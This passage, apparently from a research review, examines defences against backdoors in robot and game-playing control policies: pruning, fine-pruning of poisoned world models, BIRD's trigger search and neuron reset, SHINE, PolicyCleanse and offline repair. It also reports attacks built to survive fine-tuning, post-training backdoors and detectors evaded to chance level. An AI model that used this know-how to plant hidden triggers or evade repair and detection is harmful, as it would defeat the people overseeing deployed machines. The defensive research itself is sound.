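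Removing the smallest 30% of weights did not reduce success, but removing 40% cut it to 27.5% and removing 50% cut it to zero. A defender who prunes in small steps might get little warning before the policy fails. Chen, Hou and colleagues' pruning rule combines weight size, activity and action error. When they dropped the action error, success at 40% sparsity fell from 72.5% to 17.5%. Fine-pruning also ranks by activity without measuring the effect on the action. It ranks neurons rather than weights, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it is a reason to prefer a ranking based on how much the action changes.

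Jabbour, Kim and colleagues (2025) got much worse results in *Don't Run with Scissors*. Removing half the weights cut the success rate of OpenVLA, a manipulation model with 7 billion parameters, from 85.2% to zero, and that of a navigation model from 43.0% to zero. The share of episodes with a safety violation rose from 33.4% to as much as 51.6% for OpenVLA, and from 23% to as much as 100% for navigation. They cite a language model that lost only 3–7% of its accuracy under similar pruning. They suggest that the robot models are fragile because their weight matrices spread the useful signal over many directions, so even small weights matter.

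Chen, Hou and colleagues also pruned half of OpenVLA's weights, smallest first, and its success rate fell from 89.5% to 74.5%. Differences in method and tasks make this result easier to reconcile with that of Jabbour and colleagues. Chen, Hou and colleagues left the image-processing part of the model alone and chose weights without a fixed pattern. Jabbour and colleagues removed two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that suits fast hardware but forces the loss of some important weights. Pruning only the language part raised their average manipulation success across two models from 3.6% to 17.5%. Chen, Hou and colleagues also tested a version of OpenVLA trained on the one set of tasks they used.

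Policies can keep most of their skill after losing whole channels if they are retrained. In *SPAR*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) pruned a 3.4-billion-parameter robot policy while fine-tuning it. Cutting the inner width of its feed-forward blocks to about 10% of the original lowered average success on simulated tasks only from 96.8% to 96.45%. When they also narrowed the signal that passes between blocks to about 10%, success fell to 84.55%, and further reinforcement learning in a simulator raised it to 93.45%.

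Standard tests can miss some of the lost skill. One pruned version, which kept about 90% of that signal's width, scored 95.9% on the standard tasks, less than a point below the original. When Zheng, Fang and colleagues varied camera angles, lighting, starting poses and other conditions, the original scored 84.0% and the pruned version 72.7%. When only the starting poses changed, the scores were 74.8% and 54.7%. Reinforcement learning closed the gap on the standard tasks but left a gap of about six points under the varied conditions. We would expect this pattern if pruning removes capacity that matters only in unusual states, such as a neuron for stumble recovery.

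### Tolerant tasks and precise ones

A running robot usually loses a little speed when its torques are slightly off. A task with a sharp boundary between success and failure may be less forgiving, though the best evidence for this comes from rounding a network's values instead of pruning its neurons. Irfan and colleagues took the 64-neuron actor that passed all five driving tasks and rounded its weights and activations to 8-bit integers. It still followed lanes and avoided pedestrians. At stop signs it stopped correctly but often never moved again, and it completed only three of eight episodes on the simpler stop-sign task. A second version, trained to tolerate the rounding, drove through the stop line in four of eight episodes. Near the line, a small change in the inputs has to switch the action from driving to holding and back, so a small error there can determine whether the episode succeeds.

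The same rounding did not harm the unpruned actor, which had 256 neurons per layer. The pruned and retrained policy drove as well as the original, but was therefore less tolerant of further disturbance. A defender who prunes a controller and then compresses it for a cheap onboard computer could run into this problem.

Irfan and colleagues also found that similarity between two policies' actions was a poor guide to how well they drove. A similarity check would have rejected the rounded 256-neuron actor, which passed every task, and would have ranked the actor that ran stop lines above the one that froze. Chen, Hou and colleagues had more success using a similar measure, the change in actions on held-out recordings, to decide which parts of the network to prune next. At 60% sparsity, the success rate was 68.5% with this measure and zero without it. Such measures seem useful for choosing what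 to prune, but not for confirming that the pruned policy still works.

Evidence from physical robots is limited. Chen, Hou and colleagues had a robot arm return table-tennis balls, which needs good timing, and the pruned policy returned 86 of 100 against 88 for the original. Zheng, Fang and colleagues cut the inner width of the feed-forward blocks to about 20% and tested a two-armed robot on six tasks, with 20 trials per task. The pruned policy succeeded in 76 of 120 trials, against 85 for the original. Both policies stood a bottle upright 19 times. The largest drop was in sorting screws and blocks into baskets, from 12 successes to 9, but with 20 trials a difference of three could easily be chance. None of these studies includes a tight insertion, such as fitting a peg into a hole, where a shift of a few hundredths in the action would be most likely to matter.

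## What happened when pruning was tried against backdoors in control tasks?

Pruning usually makes a controller less skilled, so it is only worth doing if it removes more of a backdoor than retraining does. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) provide a baseline for retraining alone in *BACKDOORL*, using four two-player games between simulated ants or humanoids in which the opponent's behaviour was the trigger. They retrained each backdoored policy, a network with two LSTM layers for memory, on 1,000 normal games. The win rate under the trigger rose in three games (from 23.8% to 39.0%, 17.0% to 23.8% and 10.9% to 22.5%) and fell in the fourth (from 9.9% to 5.0%). Further retraining barely changed these rates.

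Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *Fox in the Henhouse*. After a backdoored Atari agent played 128,000 more steps against normal opponents, its trigger's success rate fell only from 83.2% to 69.5%.

Few published experiments add pruning to this, and the most direct ones prune a different network from the actor.

### The pruned network is a world model

A world model is a network trained to predict what will happen next. Its encoder compresses an observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called the latent state. Its predictor estimates how the latent state will change if the agent takes a given action. A planner can test many action sequences in the model, keep those whose predicted outcomes come closest to the goal, sample new sequences around them, and carry out the best. Developers can also train an actor on the model's predictions, so that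 it learns without acting in the real environment.

In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues studied an owner who downloads a finished world model and adds a planner or trains a new actor, using only clean data. The attacker has altered only the world model. When a red patch appears in the camera image, the agent's actions turn towards a direction the attacker chose. The owner therefore repairs the world model, so the results are only indirect evidence about deleting neurons from an actor.

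Riaño and colleagues measured how closely the agent's action aligned with the attacker's action, using the cosine of the angle between the two. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. They counted a triggered step as hijacked if the cosine was above 0.8.

### Reacher, with a planner

In Reacher, a simulated task where a two-jointed arm has to reach a target, Riaño and colleagues tried four repairs that need only clean data. Fine-tuning retrained the world model. Fine-pruning zeroed the 10% of the predictor's hidden neurons that were least active on clean data, then retrained. Their version of adversarial neuron pruning searched for the perturbations that most harmed clean predictions and deleted the neurons with the largest perturbations. Attention distillation briefly retrained a copy of the model, then trained the original to match both the clean data and the copy's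 internal activity.

| Repair | Clean success | Triggered success | Hijacked steps | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 10.6% | 95.0% | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuning | 81% | 8% | 39.2% | 0.40 |
| Fine-pruning, 10% | 82% | 7% | 38.7% | 0.39 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning, 10% | 80% | 3% | 86.3% | 0.89 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning, 20% | 77% | 5% | 61.5% | 0.69 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning, 80% | 32% | 16% | 23.1% | 0.07 |
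| Attention distillation | 67% | 5% | 27.2% | 0.22 |

Fine-pruning and fine-tuning gave almost the same results. Fine-pruning includes retraining, so the pruning step seems to have added nothing. The dose may have been too small. In the image classifiers of 2018, attack success collapsed only after 68–82% of a layer's neurons had gone, and the original procedure keeps pruning until clean performance drops. Here clean success hadn't dropped at 10%. (It hadn't really risen either, since the unrepaired model's clean success varied by about nine points between random seeds.)

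Adversarial neuron pruning left most of the backdoor in place at the 10% and 20% settings. At 80% it wrecked the model, which by itself lowers the share of hijacked steps. To avoid counting such cases as successes, *TARE* accepts a repair of an image classifier only if clean accuracy stays within 20 points of its starting value. The 80% setting lost 46 points, so it fails that standard. Light pruning also works poorly outside control tasks. When *TARE* limited adversarial neuron pruning to a two-point loss of accuracy on small photographs, the average attack success rate was still 51%.

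Some triggered steps would also count as hijacked by chance. The 0.8 cosine threshold corresponds to an angle of 37°, so with two joints, an arm moving in a random direction would fall within that angle of the attacker's chosen direction on about 20% of steps. Riaño and colleagues stress that more than a quarter of triggered steps stay aligned with the target after the repairs that retrain the model. Most of the 27.2% for attention distillation could be chance, although the mean cosine of 0.22 suggests that the trigger still pulls the arm somewhat toward the target. The 39% for fine-tuning and fine-pruning is clearly above chance.

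Fine-pruning cut hijacked steps by more than half, yet the arm reached its target in only 7% of triggered episodes, down from 10.6% before the repair. No repair that left the model usable had a triggered success rate above 8%. The arm largely stopped moving where the attacker wanted but didn't go back to moving towards its own target. The pruned image classifiers often failed in the same way.

### How much of the failure comes from the patch?

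A red patch might disrupt any world model, with or without a backdoor. To check this, Riaño and colleagues put clean world models through the same retraining and tested them with the same patch. The patch did not pull the actions towards the attacker's direction in any of the eight tasks, and it did little harm in seven of them.

| Task | Controller | Without patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|---|
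| Walker, walking | actor | 940 | 940 |
| Walker, running | actor | 579 | 540 |
| Quadruped, walking | actor | 591 | 585 |
| Cheetah, running | actor | 887 | 875 |
| PushT (push an object into place) | planner | 96% | 94% |
| TwoRoom (navigate between rooms) | planner | 87% | 87% |
| Cube (handle a block) | planner | 68% | 60% |
| Reacher | planner | 81% | 52% |

Reacher is the exception, and it is also the planner task on which Riaño and colleagues tested the repairs. They attribute the failure that remains after repair to the backdoor, but on Reacher some of it comes from the patch itself, which lowered a clean model's success by 29 points. A perfect repair would make the poisoned model behave like a clean one, so the fair target is about 52% success under the trigger, not 80%. Fine-tuning reached 8% and fine-pruning 7%, both roughly 45 points short.

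They argue that the repairs, which come from image classification, failed because they act on the wrong part of the problem. In the poisoned world model, the trigger puts the latent state in a region that clean data never reach, where the model's predictions are false. The planner then optimises its actions against those predictions, which amplifies the error. Retraining on clean data doesn't correct the predictions because it never visits that region. Similarly, fine-tuning on clean data couldn't change the weight on the trigger input in the earlier two-neuron example.

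The explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't rule out others. The fine-pruning test may have targeted the wrong part of the model. It deleted neurons in the predictor but none in the encoder, which processes the camera image first. Pruning both parts, and more heavily, might work better or might only damage the model sooner.

### Walker, with an actor

The second set of tests used Walker, a simulated two-legged robot whose return can reach 1,000. After each repair of the world model, Riaño and colleagues trained a new actor inside it for the equivalent of 160,000 environment steps. The trigger never appeared during this training.

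| Repair | Clean return | Triggered return | Hijacked steps | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 961 | 42 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning | 946 | 24 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Fine-pruning, 10% | 947 | 42 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning, 10% | 564 | 10 | 0% | 0.69 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning, 20% | 920 | 22 | 0% | 0.12 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning, 80% | 197 | 6 | 0% | 0.16 |
| Attention distillation | 953 | 42 | 100% | 1.00 |

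Fine-pruning had no visible effect on the backdoor. The fine-pruned actor walked almost as well as before when the trigger was absent, and took the attacker's action on every step when it was present.

Adversarial neuron pruning reduced hijacked steps to zero at every setting, but at 10% this is partly an effect of the cut-off for counting a step as hijacked. The mean cosine was still 0.69, which is a strong pull in the attacker's direction. An actor that drove five of the robot's six joints fully in that direction and the sixth fully the other way would have a cosine of 0.67, and the step would not count as hijacked.

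At 20% pruning, the pull had nearly gone and clean return was still 920, the best result for pruning in either set of tests. But triggered return was 22, compared with about 940 for an actor using a clean world model with the patch in view. The robot would still walk normally without the patch and fail when it appeared, as before the repair, so this pruning would not stop an attacker who only wants the machine to fail.

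After adversarial neuron pruning, the clean return was 564 with 10% of neurons pruned, 920 with 20% and 197 with 80%. The rise from 10% to 20% is strange. If the ranking of neurons stayed the same, the model pruned by 20% lacks every neuron that the model pruned by 10% lacks, plus as many again, so it should not support a better walker. Removing the extra neurons could have helped, for instance if they were distorting predictions once the first group had gone, but noise seems more likely. Each figure depends on training a new actor from scratch, and Riaño and colleagues give one value per setting without a spread. Actors trained in intact models differed little (the spread between seeds was about 18 points of return), but training inside a damaged model may be much less reliable. The drop to 197 is easier to believe because pruning 80% also ruined the model in Reacher. These figures don't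 show that 20% is the right amount to prune.

Their test of stronger retraining was uneven in the same way. They varied the learning rate and the amount of clean data, and repeated each setting on a world model with no backdoor. Each entry gives the return without the trigger, then with it.

| Clean data | Learning rate | Poisoned model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.0001 | 952 → 17 | 957 → 955 |
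| Full | 0.001 | 811 → 65 | 863 → 846 |
| Full | 0.003 | 648 → 670 | 156 → 121 |
| Limited | 0.0001 | 964 → 49 | 957 → 954 |
| Limited | 0.001 | 959 → 120 | 890 → 865 |
| Limited | 0.003 | 52 → 59 | 51 → 43 |

At the highest learning rate, with the full data, the gap between clean and triggered return disappeared, though clean return fell by about a third. No other repair in the study closed the gap and left a model that could still walk. The same treatment reduced the clean model's return to 156, which is hard to explain except by unstable training, so the 648 may have been lucky. With limited data, the same learning rate destroyed both models. A firm with only a few logs of its machine is closer to the limited-data case.

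Riaño and colleagues also tried detecting the trigger at run time without changing the model. One detector, STRIP, blends the current image with eight clean ones and checks whether the planned action stays the same, which suggests that a trigger is controlling it. It separated patched images from clean ones perfectly (an AUC of 1.00), but its AUC was only 0.72 when the trigger was faint noise over the whole image. Running the same check on the encoder's output took less compute and caught both kinds of trigger, but when the researchers changed the attack to evade it, the AUC fell to 0.49, which is chance. An adapted scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger also gave overlapping scores for poisoned and clean models when it wasn't given the attacker's target state. Even with a perfect detector, the controller would need a safe action for the flagged step, because a walking robot can't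 simply stop moving.

### A trigger whose effect outlasts it

In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a second world-model test, this time on DreamerV3, an agent that chooses its actions with an actor network. The task was Finger Spin, in which a simulated finger keeps a hinged body spinning. The trigger was a coloured ball that appeared halfway through the episode and stayed visible for 16% of it. The agent tended to keep taking the attacker's action after the ball had gone. For fine-pruning, the researchers deleted features and then retrained on clean interaction.

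| Repair | Clean return | Return lost under the trigger | Error from the attacker's action, ball visible | Same error, ball gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 654 | 50.3% | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| Fine-pruning, 5% | 646 | 31.2% | 0.025 | 0.395 |
| Fine-pruning, 15% | 614 | 28.3% | 0.026 | 0.534 |

The error is the typical distance from the attacker's action per action component, and for an agent with no backdoor it is about 0.92. So while the ball was visible, the repaired agent still took almost exactly the attacker's action. The unrepaired agent lost 50% of its return, which is what it would lose if it earned nothing from the halfway point onwards. The fine-pruned agents lost about 30%, so they seem to have resumed the task part of the time once the ball had gone. That is a real improvement for a spinning toy, but a car could crash during the 16% of the trip when the ball is in view.

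The test doesn't separate the effects of pruning and retraining, and each figure comes from ten episodes. Fine-pruning still did better than the other two repairs that Huang, Liang and colleagues adapted. SHINE, which finds the features behind the agent's decisions and retrains it to rely on them less, cut clean return to 438 and left the backdoor as strong as before. An adaptation of Neural Cleanse that also filtered the agent's inputs had almost no effect.

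Both world-model studies used light fine-pruning, 10% in one and at most 15% in the other. Heavier pruning was less feasible in Finger Spin, because clean return had already fallen by 6% at the 15% setting.

### Pruning the policy itself

There is less evidence on actors. When Dai and colleagues pruned the trigger-responsive neurons of a backdoored Decision Transformer, clean return fell along with attack success. Retraining the same kind of network worked much better. On Half-Cheetah, retraining with ten clean trajectories and a tenth of the original training steps reduced attack success to about 4% and kept clean return at about 92% of an unattacked model's.

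Gong and colleagues found the opposite. Their poisoned policies kept their backdoors after retraining of the same relative length. How the backdoor was added probably matters. Dai and colleagues added theirs to a finished model with a short round of fine-tuning on ten trajectories, and another short round may be enough to displace it, whereas the backdoors of Gong and colleagues formed with the policy over the whole of training. The two studies also measure attack success differently. Dai and colleagues require every joint to be close to its target, so a small drift in one joint counts as a repair. They note that the retrained model's actions stayed near the attacker's target, so part of the backdoor remained even though the attack no longer met the cut-off.

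The only fine-pruning result with figures for larger robot policies is hard to interpret. It comes from *State Backdoor* (2026), which uses a robot arm's starting pose as the trigger, so nothing unusual appears in the camera image. The attack worked on five policies that learned manipulation tasks from demonstrations, including the vision-language-action model OpenVLA and a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from a random guess. When the researchers pruned up to 10% of a network, attack success stayed above 90% and normal performance got worse. The paper doesn't identify which of the five networks they pruned, so it is unclear whether the result applies to the diffusion policy. The paper also describes fine-pruning as removing neurons with large weights, whereas the original method removes the least active ones. Tasks often depend on neurons with large weights,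 which might explain why normal performance fell after so little pruning.

*Robot Collapse* (2024) reports a more favourable outcome. In a robot system built around a vision-language model, pruning and fine-tuning a backdoored model each made the attack less successful without hurting the system's normal performance. This was the paper's simplest attack. In the stronger versions, the defender can reach the model only through a remote service and so cannot prune its weights.

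Other work on vision-language-action models has tested only retraining, and it found backdoors hard to remove. In *BadVLA* (2025), retraining a backdoored model on a new set of simulated tasks restored most of its normal skill, often to above 90% success, but the attack still succeeded 98.2% of the time on one such set. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) presents an attack designed to survive a user's fine-tuning, with success rates of 95.3% on simulated tasks and 79.8% on a real robot. Pruning such models more heavily would harm their normal performance. A visual trigger enters through the image-processing part of the network, and Jabbour and colleagues found that pruning this part of a clean OpenVLA did nearly five times as much damage per parameter as pruning the language part.

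The world-model findings may not apply to small fully connected actors like those that Gong and colleagues poisoned, and nobody seems to have tested pruning on such actors. In a world model, there is a planner or a newly trained actor between the damaged network and the motors, and according to Riaño and colleagues it makes the damage worse. A two-layer actor sets the torques directly, so its response to the trigger has to pass through the same few hundred neurons that a defender would prune.

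## Does resetting neurons and retraining work better than deleting them?

Deleting neurons makes a policy worse at its task when the same neurons serve both the task and the trigger. The alternative is to reset the suspect neurons and then retrain the whole network to recover any skill lost in the reset. BIRD, the repair method proposed by Chen and colleagues, does this, and its results are far better than any published for pruning a policy. It also requires more than pruning does, since the defender needs the policy's value network and a clean environment to run the policy in.

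### How BIRD works

BIRD relies on a side effect of how backdoors are usually planted. During poisoned training, the attacker gives the agent a very high reward for taking the bad action when the trigger is present. The agent's value network Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s, learns from the same rewards. It therefore assigns high values to triggered states, and a defender can use it to search for the trigger.

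1. Search for a perturbation Δ, a change to the observations, that the value network rates as highly as possible.
2. Run the policy with Δ added to every observation and measure the real reward. If it collapses, treat the policy as backdoored and Δ as the trigger.
3. With Δ present, record every neuron's activation and select the 10 to 30 most active neurons.
4. Reset those neurons to zero.
5. Retrain the whole policy with PPO in an environment where Δ keeps appearing, using the real rewards and limiting how far the policy's clean behaviour can drift.

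The search in step 1 solves

$$\max_{\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s+\Delta)\; Q(s+\Delta,\, a)\Big],$$

where s ranges over the states the policy visits. Many perturbations would raise this quantity, so Chen and colleagues add penalties that favour small, smooth ones, because known attacks on game images use small solid patches. The search uses the value network only to score perturbations. Following its gradients could lead to patterns that fool the value network without changing what the agent does.

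Step 2 compares the average real reward with and without Δ:

$$\phi = \frac{\bar R(\pi, \Delta) - \bar R(\pi)}{R_{range}}.$$

R_range is the largest reward difference possible in the environment. A clean policy's value network has learned from real rewards, so a perturbation to which it assigns a high value should help the agent or have no effect, and φ should be near zero or positive. BIRD flags the policy when φ is −0.9 or lower.

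Chen and colleagues tested this on five backdoored and five clean policies per task. The detector's F1 score was 1.0 in one of the team games described below and 0.909 on the Atari game Qbert, but only 0.667 on You-Shall-Not-Pass, a contest between two simulated humanoids. Flagging all ten policies would also score 0.667. You-Shall-Not-Pass was the only continuous-control task where they compared detection rules in detail.

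Steps 3 and 4 choose neurons in nearly the opposite way to fine-pruning, which removes those least active on clean data. Suppose a walking robot's policy has a neuron that drives ordinary walking and outputs 3 on every step, a stumble-recovery neuron that averages 0.02, and a trigger neuron that outputs 4 under the trigger and 0 otherwise. Fine-pruning deletes the trigger neuron first and the recovery neuron second. If BIRD resets two neurons, it resets the trigger neuron and the walking neuron. BIRD therefore spares skills that rarely appear in clean logs, but it can do a lot of immediate damage to ordinary behaviour, which step 5 has to undo.

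That damage would be greater in a small network, since thirty neurons are about 6% of an actor with two layers of 256 but almost a quarter of one with two layers of 64. Ranking tanh neurons by raw activation is as unreliable here as in fine-pruning, because a trigger neuron whose activation drops to −0.98 would rank near the bottom.

Resetting a neuron may not differ much from deleting it. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias are all zero, the ReLU's input is always zero. Common software treats the ReLU's slope at that point as zero, so the neuron gets no gradient and never learns again. Whether a zero reset leaves a usable neuron therefore depends on which weights it covers. ReDo avoids the problem by using random incoming weights.

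### The limit on clean behaviour

In step 5, BIRD limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the retrained policy and the original one on clean states. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed σ, this divergence is d²/(2σ²), where d is the distance the mean action moves. With σ = 0.1, a shift of 0.05 gives a divergence of 0.125. Lowering the limit to 0.02 would allow a shift of only 0.02. For a continuous controller, the limit therefore caps how far the clean torques can move.

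Chen and colleagues justify the limit with a bound on the change in clean return η:

$$|\eta(\pi_{new}) - \eta(\pi_{old})| \le C\, \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{new}(s)\,\|\,\pi_{old}(s)\big).$$

The change in reward can't be bounded by a fixed C times the divergence. For example, an agent might choose with equal probability between a button that gives a reward of 1 and a button that gives 0. If retraining raises the probability of choosing the first button from 0.50 to 0.51, the expected reward changes by 0.01 and the divergence is about 0.0002, which is 50 times smaller. If the probability rises to only 0.501, the divergence is 500 times smaller than the change in reward. A correct bound uses the square root of the divergence, so dividing the divergence limit by four only halves the largest loss the bound allows. The limit is still sensible to use in training, but the evidence that it preserves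 skill comes from experiments.

### Results on games and simulated robots

Chen and colleagues repaired five backdoored policies per task and scored each over 1,000 games, clean and triggered. In the Atari games, the trigger was a 3×3 patch added to every frame. The other three tasks were ant and humanoid contests from *BACKDOORL* with continuous actions, where the trigger was a fixed sequence of moves by the opponent at the start. Atari results are scores, and the rest are win rates.

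| Task | Clean, before and after BIRD | Triggered, no repair | Triggered, clean fine-tuning | Triggered, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 → 320 | 8 | 11 | 269 |
| Space Invaders | 610 → 529 | 19 | 21 | 543 |
| Qbert | 13,488 → 13,389 | 150 | 173 | 12,694 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 → 1,741 | 146 | 159 | 1,686 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 52.8% → 48.2% | 16.5% | 18.4% | 46.7% |
| Sumo-Humans | 28.9% → 27.2% | 11.2% | 12.5% | 25.1% |
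| Run-To-Goal-Ants | 49.7% → 44.2% | 22.5% | 21.5% | 43.1% |

Fine-tuning on clean games did almost nothing, as in the earlier tests of the same kind of attack. BIRD restored most of the lost performance everywhere. In a battle game where a team of agents cooperates, it raised the win rate with the trigger present from 6.5% to 70.9% for agents trained with one algorithm and from 1.3% to 90.7% for agents trained with another.

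In the three continuous-control games, BIRD recovered 76% to 83% of the win rate lost to the trigger. Most of the remaining shortfall seems to be skill lost in the repair. The repaired ants won 44.2% of clean games and 43.1% of triggered ones, so the trigger had little effect, but they had won 49.7% of clean games before the repair. The pattern was similar in the other two games, where the clean win rate fell by 4.6 points in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 1.7 in Sumo-Humans. These differences are about as large as the spread between the five policies (roughly 1 to 6 points).

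BIRD has the best results of any repair that targets specific neurons in a policy with continuous actions. Those results are win rates, which measure only how often the policy won, so they don't show how well BIRD would preserve a precise skill.

Two later groups reran BIRD on Atari. Vyas and colleagues, in their work on post-training backdoors, tested it against an ordinary backdoor and got scores after repair of 275 on Breakout and 548 on Space Invaders, very close to the original figures. *Plan2Cleanse*, which measures Breakout on a different scale, reports that BIRD raised the triggered score from 16.25 to 19.90, compared with a clean score of 22.93 before repair. It also reports a clean score of 19.90 after BIRD, a loss of 13%. That loss is uncertain, because for each game, Breakout and Pong, BIRD's clean and triggered scores match to the last digit, including the spread, which probably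 means one measurement was entered twice. The *Plan2Cleanse* rerun also limited BIRD to between 30,000 and 50,000 environment steps, which is little training for an Atari agent.

### What the reset adds

Chen and colleagues tested the reset by removing it and keeping the rest of the procedure, including the reconstructed trigger.

| Task | No repair | Retraining without the reset | Retraining with the reset |
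|---|---|---|---|
| Team game (COMA agents) | 1.3% | 6.7% | 90.7% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 16.5% | 29.5% | 46.7% |
| Qbert | 150 | printed as "0.0%" | 12,694 |

The Qbert entry is in the wrong unit, since Qbert has a score and not a win rate. If it means a score of zero, the triggered policy did worse after retraining than with no repair, which is possible but can't be confirmed from the printed value. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, retraining alone produced 13 of the 30 points gained, and the reset added the other 17.

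The reset probably matters because the reconstructed trigger differs from the real one. When Chen and colleagues retrained with the reconstructed trigger without resetting any neurons, the policy stopped responding to the reconstruction but often still responded to the real trigger. Retraining can teach a network to detect the reconstruction and cancel its effect while the path that the real trigger uses stays intact. The two triggers activate many of the same neurons, so first resetting the neurons that the reconstruction activates removes part of that path.

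Chen and colleagues did not compare resetting neurons with deleting them. They never permanently deleted the same neurons and retrained the rest, or reset an equal number of random neurons. Their ablation therefore shows that resetting neurons helps retraining, but not that the reset neurons need to be used again. They list combining their method with neuron pruning as future work.

In other Space Invaders tests, the repaired policy had triggered scores between 501 and 629 when the patch was changed to a circle or triangle, or enlarged to 7×7. Poisoning 40% of the training states, instead of the usual 10%, lowered the triggered score after repair to 428 and the clean score to 471. Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the reset and penalises large weights during training so that no neuron reaches an extreme activation. Against this attack, BIRD raised the triggered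 score from 170 to 512 and lowered the clean score from 582 to 563.

That last test is easier than it looks. BIRD selects the 10 to 30 most active neurons regardless of their absolute activation, so shrinking every weight may not change which neurons it selects. The penalty also weakened the backdoor, so the triggered score was 170 instead of 19. A harder test would use an attacker who trains the trigger neurons to be less active than the neurons used to play the game.

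### Retraining without choosing neurons

*SHINE* and *PolicyCleanse* also look for the trigger, but they retrain the policy without picking out any neurons. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) starts from episodes that went badly while the agent was running in a possibly poisoned environment. One model finds the time steps that contributed most to the failure. A second finds the smallest part of the observation that still produces the agent's action at those steps, and SHINE treats that part as the trigger. It then retrains the policy with PPO in the same environment, limiting how far the policy's behaviour moves in both clean and triggered states.

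SHINE's figures are at least as good as BIRD's, though the comparison is rough because the two papers trained different policies and showed the trigger at different rates. SHINE raised the triggered win rate from 17.9% to 48.2% in You-Shall-Not-Pass, from 10.4% to 32.4% in Sumo-Humans and from 16.2% to 52.4% in Run-To-Goal-Ants, with hardly any loss in clean games. Retraining in the poisoned environment without first finding the trigger gave 27.8%, 23.6% and 37.6%. SHINE identified the opponent's trigger moves in these games with F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.98. If a defender knows the trigger that accurately, choosing which neurons to change may be unnecessary.

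Some of SHINE's gains come from extra training. SHINE raised a clean Breakout agent's score in the poisoned environment from 19.5 to 25.0, though the agent had no backdoor to remove. Other researchers have had mixed results with SHINE. *Plan2Cleanse* reports being unable to reach the published performance, despite using the official code and corresponding with SHINE's first author, while Vyas and colleagues restored all three of their Atari agents with it. SHINE also failed in the *TrojanWorld* test.

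*PolicyCleanse* handles backdoors triggered by an opponent's moves. It trains its own opponent to make the suspect agent lose. The opponent acts for 40 steps against ants or 10 against humanoids, then stands still for 50 steps while the defender checks whether the agent collapses. Moves that cause a collapse count as a trigger even if they differ from the attacker's. The method then finds better actions for the agent in those situations and trains it by behavioural cloning on a mixture of corrected and normal games. It doesn't need a value network, and it can find the trigger without access to the policy's weights.

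PolicyCleanse needs a simulator and a lot of data. Its cloning stage used 10,000 normal games for one ant task and 100,000 for each humanoid task. When *Plan2Cleanse* reran PolicyCleanse with a smaller budget, a humanoid's triggered win rate rose only from 34.7% to 39.7%, compared with 47.0% for an agent without a backdoor. In the same rerun, random moves set off the ants' backdoor in 59% of trials, about as often as PolicyCleanse's trained opponent (60%), so that backdoor was easy to find.

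### Backdoors added after training

Vyas and colleagues tested BIRD and SHINE against a backdoor that an attacker adds to an Atari agent after training, and against an ordinary one planted during training. The table gives the average score after each repair, with the trigger present. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

| Game | BIRD, ordinary backdoor | BIRD, post-training backdoor | SHINE, ordinary backdoor | SHINE, post-training backdoor |
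|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.0 | −19.9 | 20.9 | −20.4 |
| Breakout | 275.0 | 16.9 | 330.0 | 5.0 |
| Space Invaders | 548.0 | 263.5 | 545.0 | 190.0 |

On Pong, the agents that BIRD repaired lost almost every point. BIRD's results on Space Invaders were less clear-cut, with scores ranging from 115 to 620, compared with about 600 for a healthy agent.

BIRD probably fails at step 1 because its value network was trained before the attacker changed the policy. The network never learned to associate the trigger with reward, so the search can't find it. The reset then uses the wrong perturbation and wipes the wrong neurons. This can't fully explain the results, because SHINE also failed, and it locates the trigger from failed episodes without using the value network. Vyas and colleagues blame existing defences' focus on finding triggers in the observations and recommend analysing neuron activations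 instead.

The failure is only weak evidence that resetting can't remove such a backdoor. The backdoor depended on one neuron per layer, so resetting the right neurons should have been enough, but the method had trouble finding them.

Retraining can also plant the backdoor again if the training software itself is compromised, as Vyas and colleagues point out. Deleting neurons avoids this risk because it doesn't require running a training library.

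### Repair from recorded data alone

A firm with a finished controller and clean machine logs but no simulator can't run BIRD as published. No version for fixed datasets seems to have appeared by late 2026, and only some of BIRD's steps would be fairly easy to adapt.

In principle, the search for a trigger doesn't need a simulator, because the logs supply the states to average over, but it does need the supplier's value network. Several offline algorithms train one, and in the BAFFLE attack the poisoned records carry high rewards, so that network may well give the trigger a high value. But a supplier can deliver the actor alone or, as Chen and colleagues recognise, replace the poisoned value network with a harmless one. Training a new value network on the clean logs wouldn't help, because those logs don't contain the attacker's rewards. The firm would then be in the same position as BIRD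 facing a post-training backdoor.

Policies that learn by copying recorded actions have no value network. Dai and colleagues varied the rewards in the poisoned data for their Decision Transformers and found that attack success hardly changed, because these models fit the actions and don't try to maximise reward. A search for a perturbation that raises expected reward therefore has nothing to optimise in these policies. The penalties in BIRD's search would also need replacing, since a preference for smooth patches doesn't apply to a list of joint speeds.

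SHINE's first stage could be more useful to the firm if the attacker has already struck. It works on recorded episodes and their total rewards, and Yuan and colleagues report that 20 failed episodes are enough to identify a trigger. A firm would have the right data if its machine had fallen over 20 times under suspicious circumstances, but not if it had only clean logs.

Confirming that a candidate is the trigger is harder. BIRD does this by adding the perturbation and checking whether the reward collapses, which without a simulator means deliberately making the real machine fail. The firm could instead measure how much the perturbation changes the policy's actions on logged states, but a clean policy's actions also change when its sensor readings do.

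The retraining step is the easiest to replace. PPO needs an environment because it learns from rewards, but the repaired policy doesn't have to discover good actions. The original policy already produces them when the trigger is absent. The defender can therefore take each logged state s, add the reconstructed trigger Δ, and train the network to output the original policy's clean action:

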